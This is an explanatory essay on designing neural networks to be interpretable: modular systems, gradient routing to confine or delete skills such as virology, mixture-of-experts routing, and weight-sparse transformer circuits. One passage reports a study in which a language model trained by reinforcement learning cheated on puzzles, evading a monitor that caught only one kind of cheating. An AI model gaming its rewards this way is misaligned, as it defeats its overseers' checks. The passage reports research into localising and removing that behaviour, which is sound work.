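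### Why separate parts should be easier to understand

The essay *Search versus design* makes a general argument for dividing systems into parts. Engineers break a design into parts and give each part a simple, accurate description. A programmer can use a database knowing only that one command stores a row and another retrieves it. The programmer doesn't need to know where the computer keeps the data until something goes wrong, and can then examine that part alone. Aviation regulators similarly rely on the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works as well as on test flights.

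Training a neural network is roughly a search for whatever reduces the error, and it does not favour parts that people can describe. The essay argues that easily understood networks are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so training will almost certainly move away from them unless it also rewards networks for being understandable. It gives no experiment to support this.

Its main example is a program that must sort lists of whole numbers without ever making a mistake. A network might pass a million tests, but those tests only cover lists up to a certain length and numbers up to a certain size, so they don't establish what it does with longer lists or larger numbers. A person can check a written sorting program piece by piece and show that it works for lists of any length.

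The Moorfields system combines the two approaches, because people designed the interface between the parts and the parts themselves were trained. The mapping network can therefore be described simply as turning a scan into a map of tissues. Testing on the second scanner showed that this description was accurate only for familiar machines. A useful description of a trained part must therefore include the conditions under which it holds, which only testing can establish.

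Engineers can also divide a system too early. *Search versus design* describes software teams that draw up an elaborate set of parts before they understand the problem, and then build around divisions that turn out to be wrong. Retinal specialists had decades of experience when they chose their tissue labels. Designers in newer fields may have to build a working system first to learn which divisions make sense.

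### Modules or one network in a self-driving car

The same choice arises in self-driving cars. In a modular design, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path. In an end-to-end design, one network goes from the sensor data to a path or to the steering and brakes. Tesla and the British company Wayve are known for end-to-end driving, while Waymo's robotaxis developed from modular designs.

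The case for modules is clearest after a mistake. Suppose a car brakes too late for a cyclist. Engineers can check whether the perception module listed the cyclist, whether the prediction module expected the bicycle to turn, and whether the planning module left enough room. Each failure needs a different repair, and engineers can test the repaired module on thousands of recorded scenes before putting it back in the car. With an end-to-end network, they have the video, the path and a vast number of activations, but no list of objects. They can still experiment, such as by editing the cyclist out of the video.

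The argument for a single end-to-end network is that such lists leave out useful information. An entry might give a pedestrian's position, speed and direction but not record that she has just looked over her shoulder at the road, which a human driver would take as a sign that she is about to cross. Engineers could add where people are looking, but they would first have to realise that it matters and then label examples. An end-to-end network can learn to use the cue directly from the video if that improves its driving.

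Modules can also discard uncertainty. Suppose the perception module gives a 45% chance that a dark shape is a person, and the list includes only objects with a probability above 50%. The planning module then receives a list with no person on it. Passing on the 45% would let it slow the car as a precaution. De Fauw and colleagues similarly gave the referral networks all five maps instead of choosing the most likely one.

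The tie between the two eye systems doesn't show which design is better for driving. The eye system makes one recommendation per scan, and a doctor has time to look at the map. A car makes decisions continuously, its own movements change what its sensors pick up next, and nobody can inspect the list of objects before the car brakes. A readable interface in a car is mainly useful to engineers and for automatic checks that compare the list with the planned path.

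Designers can keep the modules separate but train them together, so that errors in the final path also lead to adjustments in the perception module. This should reduce the loss of useful information, but it can make the labels inaccurate. For example, if the planning module tends to pass too close to parked cars, joint training might correct this by making the perception module report every parked car as half a metre closer than it is. This would improve the driving but make the log false. Adding a block of unlabelled numbers to each object's entry would also preserve more information, but it would create a side channel.

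An end-to-end car can also come with explanations. Daws (2026), in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions*, reports that researchers at the self-driving company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have built a system that explains a car's decisions in real time. Such explanations still need to be tested. If a car reports that it is slowing for a pedestrian, engineers can remove the pedestrian in a simulation. If the car slows just as much, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. A screen that displays nearby objects needs the same kind of test, because the network that draws them may not influence the car's path.

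### When readable parts interact

A system can behave in a way nobody expected even when every part matches its description. For example, a self-driving car might approach a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The perception module labels the shape first as a car, then as a bicycle, then as an unknown object. The prediction module treats each new label as a new object and starts again, so it never has enough history to work out that the shape is moving into the car's path. Changing labels are understandable when the image is difficult, and starting again is a sensible rule for new objects, but the combination is dangerous.

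Gilpin (2023) argues in *Accountability Layers* that explaining a single component fails for this reason. She proposes that each part of a system should give reasons for its actions in a shared symbolic language, and that the system should combine these into one account of the whole. In the bicycle example, the perception module would report that its label had changed twice, and the prediction module would report that each change had erased the object's history. Both reports are needed to identify the cause. Parts could also use one another's reasons to catch a problem before it leads to an accident, which Gilpin considers more valuable than a justification afterwards.

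Gilpin's short paper outlines the approach and refers to earlier work on autonomous vehicles, but gives no new test results. The approach also depends on each part's stated reasons matching how it actually reached its output. This is easy to arrange for a written rule about new objects, but much harder for the neural network that chose the labels. Gilpin describes combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning as ongoing work.

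In *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems*, Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025) make a similar complaint that clear explanations of individual models leave the overall system opaque. Their prototype predicts heart disease and displays the whole process as a chain of blocks. One block filters out unsuitable inputs, three different models make predictions, another block combines them, and a final block can overrule the result. Users can open a block to see an explanation or change its settings.

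However, the developer chooses which parts of the program the diagram shows, so it could leave out a connection that matters. Engineers can look for missing connections by holding the information at an interface fixed while they change everything before it. If the final output still changes, information is reaching it by another path.

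## Giving parts of one network separate jobs

The Moorfields team divided the work between two networks, but most large models are a single network. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so what the network learns about viruses, for instance, may end up anywhere in it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which weights each example can change. If it works, a chosen skill ends up in a known region of the network, where people can monitor it or switch it off.

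### The masked update

During training, a program computes a gradient for each weight, which is how quickly the error would grow if that weight increased. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies this step by a mask:

w ← w − η × m × g

Here w is the weight, g is its gradient and η is the step size. The mask m depends on the example and on the weight's position in the network. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training. A mask of 0 stops the example from changing the weight, although the weight still helps to produce the output.

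Suppose a network has two regions, A and B, and its output for a Spanish word is a + b, the sum of one weight from each region. The correct output is 8, both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.25. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and 8, both weights have the same gradient, a + b − 8.

In ordinary training the first gradient is −8, so both weights rise by 2 and the output becomes 4. The next gradient is −4, so both rise by 1. They eventually settle at 4 each, and deleting region B would remove only half the skill. If the mask is 0 in region A for Spanish words, only b moves, first to 2, then to 3.5 and eventually to 8. Deleting region B then leaves an output of 0.

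In the same example, a Spanish word that someone forgets to label can change both regions. If it arrives when b is 2, the gradient is −6 and a rises by 1.5, which puts some Spanish in the wrong region. If it arrives after b has reached 8, the gradient is 0 and a doesn't change. Cloud and colleagues think something similar happens in real networks, and call it absorption. In their account, once a region has learned a skill from labelled examples, it also handles related unlabelled ones, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn. This would be useful because nobody can label every relevant sentence in a huge training set.

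In their own experiments, Cloud and colleagues put the mask on the signals from which the program computes the gradients. If δᵥ is how quickly the error grows with the output of unit v, their rule is:

δᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ × δᵤ × ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every unit u that receives v's output, ∂u/∂v is how strongly v affects u, and αᵥᵤ is the mask for that connection. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training.

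### What ended up where

The clearest result comes from images of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and then redraw it. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a strong test because it shows that the information was missing from those 16 numbers, not merely unused. Leaving digits out of training wouldn't have achieved this, because a network trained on only half of the digits could still compress the other half well enough to redraw them.

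Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a model with 303 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), researchers let training on the token "California" change only the parameters that feed one position in the model's internal list of numbers. Afterwards, that position was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not applied this restriction to those words. Adding a single number at that position steered the model towards writing about California.

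To remove a skill, the researchers used gradient routing to train a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, with extra neurons for stories that mentioned forests or trees, then deleted those neurons after training. When some of the forest and tree stories were unlabelled, deleting the neurons removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones. When all of them were labelled, retraining was more reliable. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when the researchers routed more text.

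A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, shows the damage more clearly. The team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons and trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it. Finally, they trained it on two virology examples to see whether its virology skill came back. The table gives the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse.

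| Text | Before removal | After removal | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology-related | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Ordinary web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Removing the neurons at first harmed the model's predictions slightly more on ordinary text than on virology text, so those neurons must have been doing general work too. The repair undid nearly all of the harm on ordinary text. By the end, the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology-related text and about 3% less on ordinary text (both as geometric averages), so it had lost some of its knowledge of virology but kept much of it.

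Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a diamond rather than a ghost on a 5-by-5 grid. In most episodes, the training program couldn't identify which of the two the agent had reached. The policy contained a small network for diamonds, another for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the program could identify the object, only the network for that object learned from the episode. Otherwise, both could learn. After training, the team used the diamond network alone. With 5% of goals identifiable, this network did about as well as other methods did with 30%. An agent trained only on rewards learned to avoid ghosts that the program could identify but seek out nearby ones that it couldn't.

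This agent still behaved sensibly with half of its policy switched off, but Cloud and colleagues warn that this will not be true in general. They also found that results depended heavily on which data they routed, where they sent it and how strong they made the mask.

### Larger models and lower costs

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It masks the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the two-region example, because blocking signals between units also disturbs the training of other weights and still lets some information through. It also switches off the special region while the model trains on some of the ordinary text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

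In a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, this confined Spanish very well. The team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but the rest of the network learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many. Across models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, this percentage was lower in larger models.

Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 350 steps of further training on biology to reach the level of an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. When a conventional method was used to suppress the knowledge after training, only 50 steps were needed to recover it. Their method made training on general text less efficient, by 5% according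 to one part of the paper and 6% according to another.

One region is enough for a single forbidden subject, but a company may want to give a vaccine laboratory a model that knows virology and a bank one that knows cybersecurity. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, giving each specialist subject its own small module. The operator can switch on any combination of modules, so five versions of a model required one training run instead of five. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that received them. On fully labelled data, the versions closely matched models trained separately on filtered data.

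When half of the data had no labels, removing modules worked better than filtering the data. After removal, the model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. These scores partly reflect skill at ordinary English, which makes up much of a virology paper, so they don't show whether the model could help someone do dangerous work. The AI company Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the method, has not used it in any of its Claude models, and warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

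The technique has also worked on behaviour learned from reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on puzzles where it could cheat, with a monitor that caught only one kind of cheating. Flagged attempts could change only a removable part of the model. The model cheated on up to 38% of attempts with that part in place, and almost never once it was removed. They got a similar effect by training a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded examples, though with only one run per method. The technique often led to lower scores on the intended task than penalising cheating did, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the deleted part.

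It is still unclear whether absorption explains these results. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish region, as absorption predicts. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation of this kind in small exploratory experiments, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak. A simpler explanation for their puzzle experiment is that once a model gets its reward through one kind of cheating, training does little to push it towards another.

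### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models already have separate parts, for a different reason. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose h is the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer. The router, a small learned component, multiplies h by a table of weights P to give every expert a score, and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

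s = softmax(P h)

It selects the k experts with the largest shares and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share:

y = Σ sₑ × Eₑ(h), for the k selected experts

Here sₑ is expert e's share and Eₑ(h) is its output. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer outputs 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two are not run. Some models rescale the selected shares to add up to 1. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts per layer for each token, so it can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

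This arrangement does not favour categories that people would recognise. Designers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts. The penalty can work against recognisable categories because, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp*, if a small batch of training text is mostly about medicine, an even workload requires the router to spread medicine across all the experts.

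The router also depends on how the model represents text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that because the scores are weighted sums of h, tokens with similar representations must get similar scores. Understanding the routing is therefore at least as hard as understanding the representations. They found that texts on unrelated subjects activated nearly the same experts in the deeper layers of some models. They also describe earlier studies in which a small group of experts handled most tokens, whatever the subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls this group a "standing committee".

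### Do experts specialise?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) report the most optimistic measurements in *The Expert Strikes Back*. Across 12 models, single neurons inside experts matched single concepts more often than neurons in ordinary layers did, especially in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token. They then had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of hundreds of experts. The labels described narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), rather than broad subjects. Another language model used the labels to predict which passages activated each expert, and most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

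That score is less impressive than it looks, because half of the test passages were positive and answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. The expert also had an especially strong effect on the positive passages, which favours a label that covers only the expert's main job. Lasy and colleagues used a harder test, with 15 positive passages in every 100 and stricter rules for a match. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on that test. Labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

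Lasy and colleagues also measured how many subjects each expert covers. They used a post-hoc tool to split the models' activations into narrow features, took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, and assigned each to one of about 50 topics. An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in one topic, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, closer to random than to a single subject. One expert responded both to "spices and herbs" and to instructions in the programming language C. Labels that listed several subjects did better on the harder test, scoring 0.49 and 0.60, but still left much of the routing unexplained.

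These findings are more compatible than they seem, because an expert may do one narrow job strongly and many unrelated jobs weakly. An expert that responds to Spanish isn't necessarily "the Spanish expert", since Spanish may be a small part of what it does.

### Making experts match categories

One remedy is to have many more experts, so that fewer subjects have to share each one. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Park and others in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts grew. They also note that a similar design by Yang and others needs more experts than would use computing power efficiently. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), each expert is so small that it can only add one fixed pattern to the model's activations, at varying strength. These experts developed clear specialities, and when the same token appeared in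 different contexts, 86% of the experts it was sent to were different.

*Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity* (Chrysos, 2026) describes the mixture of decoders, which expands an ordinary layer into thousands of specialised sublayers. The method builds these sublayers from shared factors instead of storing each one separately, which keeps the storage manageable. Chrysos reports that it preserved performance much better than the alternatives in models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model.

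Designers can also restrict which experts the router may choose. In *EMO* (2026), the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Since a document usually keeps to one subject, this encourages groups of experts to specialise without subject labels. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does use labels, and applies selective gradient masking to experts. Training on hazardous text can update only a set of removable experts, training on ordinary text can update only the original ones, and the router can't select the removable experts for ordinary text.

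### Knowing where and knowing how

All of these designs can help people find where a function sits in a network. Switching that part off can confirm the location, but it doesn't explain how the function works. Roland and colleagues state that their method places "no constraints on the representations learned within each partition". In one of their models, each specialist module has about 49 million parameters and is as opaque as any other network that size.

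Such a module still counts as interpretable by design under Gao and colleagues' test, because removing it changes the output. In their survey, they separately ask for clarity about where a computation happens and about what it does. A module with a known subject mainly provides the first. That is enough for an operator to withhold virology from most customers, or to watch for when the virology module is unusually active, without knowing how it represents a virus. But the operator can't tell from the module's location whether its answers are correct, or what it will do with a question unlike any in its training data.

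Even a claim that a skill is located in one region of a network needs two tests. First, removing the region should remove the skill, and the skill should not return after some retraining. If it does return, there may be another copy elsewhere. Second, removing the region should leave other skills intact. In the 0.7-billion-parameter model, the removal damaged other skills, and the model's makers had to repair it.

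A good label for an expert explains only part of the mechanism. For example, "closes brackets in LaTeX" describes what the expert contributes, but not how the model keeps track of which brackets are open. Finding that out requires tracing the connections between individual neurons, which is much easier if training has removed most of those connections.

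## Language models with most connections removed

Labelling one neuron does little to explain how an ordinary network reaches its answer, because each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all of these connections while training small language models. (This is not the Gao team that surveyed interpretable designs.) The resulting models have as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. A weight of zero amounts to a missing connection, because whatever it multiplies has no effect.

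Researchers call a model dense if nearly all its weights are nonzero. Mixture-of-experts models are also dense in this sense, because nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

Most language models, including these, are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each place in the list is called a channel. Each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. Some layers consist of neurons, which work on one token at a time, and others consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. If one key matches the query much better than the others, the head in effect copies that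 token's value.

Most of the OpenAI models have 2,048 channels. A neuron in a dense model of that width reads from and writes to every channel, so anyone tracing what it does has 4,096 connections to follow.

### Keeping only the largest weights

After each training update, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix (a table of weights) and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and the program can keep two. An update leaves them at 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the program keeps the first two. The next update produces 0.8, −0.2, 0.25 and 0.05. The third weight is now further from zero than the second, so the program keeps it instead. A removed connection can therefore come back, which lets training search for a good set of connections as well as good values for them.

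The program starts with a dense model and steadily lowers the permitted fraction of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. It also tries to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop working, and it keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. The only part of the model that stays dense is a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. People can read this table easily, and it means the sparse parts don't have to memorise common pairs.

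Designers had earlier tried to make activations, rather than weights, easier to interpret. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, the softmax linear unit, in which strong activations in a layer suppress weak ones. More neurons came to represent a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again. Signals can't leak through a connection that has been removed. An informal post from the OpenAI team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes this certainty as the big advantage of removing connections, but says it has a "terrible cost" in computing.

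### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string, and another on whether a loop began with "for" or "while".

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight and a node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the token's list of numbers. These units are very small, so one neuron with one connection in and one out counts as three nodes and two edges.

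The pruning program gives every node a switch, which is on when a number attached to it is positive. The program adjusts these numbers in a separate round of training to minimise the model's error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training text, rather than zero, so it can't respond to the task. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 86% for the right answer.

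### Closing a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this task, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, a quote detector, is positive for both single and double marks. The other, a quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the last token, where the model must predict the closing mark.

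Suppose the text so far has five tokens, and multiplying query by key gives 5 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for the other four tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of the head's attention. If a double opening mark has a value of 1 and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs 0.97, which favours a double closing mark. A single opening mark has a value of −1, so the head outputs −0.97 and the model closes with a single mark. These numbers are invented, but the real circuit follows the same steps.

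Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account on ordinary code as well as on the task. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good but imperfect approximation of what the head does on ordinary code. They also found that only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning across all the training text.

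The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, someone might be able to find the circuit by following them, without being told which task to look for.

### Predicting a mistake

A flat Python list ends in `]` and a list of lists ends in `]]`, so to choose correctly the model must track how deeply the brackets are nested. In the circuit that does this, each opening bracket first activates a detector. Next, an attention head attends equally to every token so far, so it outputs the detector's average value. A second head then favours `]]` only if that average is high enough.

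An average is a poor way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

The figures are again invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them. A code comment with an unmatched bracket made the model close a flat list twice. When they made a nested list very long, the unpruned model closed it only once.

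This is the paper's best evidence that people had understood something about the model, because it concerns inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. The long list is a weaker test than it appears, since anyone might guess that a small model would make mistakes on a long text, and dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. The result is more convincing because the errors followed the activation of the one channel that carries the depth in the proposed circuit.

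Analysing the circuits by hand took a lot of work for a small result. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

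### Smaller circuits

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training text about equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, because the model could still do the task with everything else switched off, and necessary, because switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Doubling the number of channels and neurons roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. Training can then produce a wider range of connection patterns, and each neuron has fewer connections. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

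### Does pruning find the real circuit?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the difference was weaker and less consistent on a third. But the pruning program could also produce circuits for things the model didn't do.

In one test, the "correct" next word after a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Normal training would not teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

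Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree only if both names have the same gender, and Drori left such sentences out of the pruning data. The full model was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starts. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced a circuit that used only the second rule, and so gave the wrong pronoun whenever both names had the same gender.

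Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. With hundreds of nodes to switch off, the program can select a combination whose side effects happen to produce the right answer.

Drori attributes the problem to the pruning rather than the sparse training. He also set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, he later thought, might have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had conceded that their circuits fail the strictest available test. This test requires that a node considered irrelevant in the explanation can take any of its normal values, not just its average, without harming the result.

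This criticism only slightly weakens the bracket experiment, because the experiment led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. The criticism casts more doubt on the 16-fold figure, which compares the smallest circuits that pruning can find. Drori's results show that these may not be the circuits the model uses, and he suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method designed for faithfulness.

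### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took single nonzero weights from the neuron layers and asked when each one matters. They did this without pruning or hand-picked tasks.

Their program sets a weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, each a short piece of code. One rule, for example, is "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

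recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9, so the rule covers 90% of the weight's effect. The program then keeps the weight only where the rule *doesn't* apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes rules such as "always".

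A rule can fit one batch of text by luck, so the researchers also tested each rule on ten new batches and counted a weight as robustly explained only if the rule passed reliably.

| Model | Explained, same text | Robustly explained, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

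Drori's pair of models gives the fairest comparison, because both have the same design and training text. The sparse model's share of robustly explained weights was more than six times the dense model's. The first column shows that weaker tests can mislead, since it makes the dense models look far more readable than they are.

The rules can also be more specific than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights matter for different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

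Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no robust explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of all parameters are explained once the zeros, which need no explanation, are included. This figure is not very informative, because a model made entirely of zeros would score 100%. Their rules mostly look at one token and its neighbours, so they would miss, for example, a weight that matters only inside a quotation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

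### The cost of sparse models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

One reason is that training computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with a million nonzero weights has a billion weights in total. Graphics chips could in principle skip the zeros, but they get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The researchers list several possible software improvements that would help, but they don't expect even purpose-built chips to close the gap, because scattered connections need more wiring than regular blocks do.

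Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Even the small models do not separate concepts completely. In harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, though less so than in dense models. Some activations, such as the bracket count, carry information in their size as well as in whether they are on, so a label like "inside a list" leaves out part of what they represent.

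Even with cheaper computing, a circuit for a complex behaviour in a capable model could be enormous at this level of detail, and people would probably need AI tools to read it. Gao and colleagues accept that some abilities may have no simple description.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Nobody is likely to build a leading model this way, so Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers. At each layer they added a bridge, a pair of small translators that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

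The training also includes mixed runs, because the two models could have matching activations at one layer and then use them differently. In some runs, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge converts its activations, and the sparse model computes the remaining layers. Other runs start with the sparse model and end with the dense one. The training adjusts the sparse model to bring the output of each mixed run closer to the dense model's own output.

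Researchers can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. In one experiment, they took text that opened with a double quotation mark and altered the sparse model's quote-type channel as if the mark were single. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. In a second experiment, they altered a channel that helps predict the colon after "while True". The dense model's predictions shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

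Both experiments used four-layer models and nodes that the researchers chose by hand, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The sparse model is readable by design, but using the bridge to explain the dense model gives a post-hoc explanation, because the sparse model plays no part in the dense model's computation. A successful change shows that the two models handle quotation marks in the same way, but they might still differ in ways nobody has tested.

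Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests. They would also like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models.

### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Sparse training was partly a response to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons in dense models have one function each. If so, sparse training has less superposition to undo.

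Cammarata bases his argument partly on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that supplied the classic examples of tangled neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed readable. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs grow out of one another. For example, a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

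In a follow-up, his company tested a language model more systematically. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of a 35-billion-parameter model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than closely related text. The researchers accept that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

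According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work. He and Cammarata could both be right, since readable neurons don't by themselves explain a whole model.

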